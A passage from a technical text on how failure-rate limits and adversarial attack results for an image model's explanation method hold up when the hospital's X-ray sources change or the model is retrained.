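A failure rate applies to the source of the tested inputs. If the inputs met in use change, the rate can change even though the model and explainer are the same. Suppose the tester has established a limit of 1%, and the hospital then buys a new scanner that produces a tenth of its X-rays. If the other nine tenths are as before, the failure rate could be as high as

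$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 10.9\%,$$

because she knows nothing about explanations for the new scanner's images.

A milder shift only changes how common familiar inputs are. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely as it was during the test, the failure rate is at most $c$ times the old limit. With $c = 5$, a limit of 1% becomes 5%. The hospital would have to justify its value of $c$, which is hard for images. Sampling a few hundred new X-rays and repeating the screening will often be easier.

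The attack's interval depends on the source of the seeds in the same way. A new population of X-rays may contain far more or far fewer whose explanations can be made to fail. The failures already found remain valid, though, and a certificate for a particular seed still covers the ball around it.

Retraining the model invalidates all of these results, including the certificates. The tester can recheck each saved failure on the new model with two explainer calls, one for the seed and one for the altered input. If any still fail, she has proved that the new model has failures too. If none do, she has learned little, because the attack found those inputs by exploiting the old model's weaknesses. She has to attack the new model afresh, with settings tuned for it.
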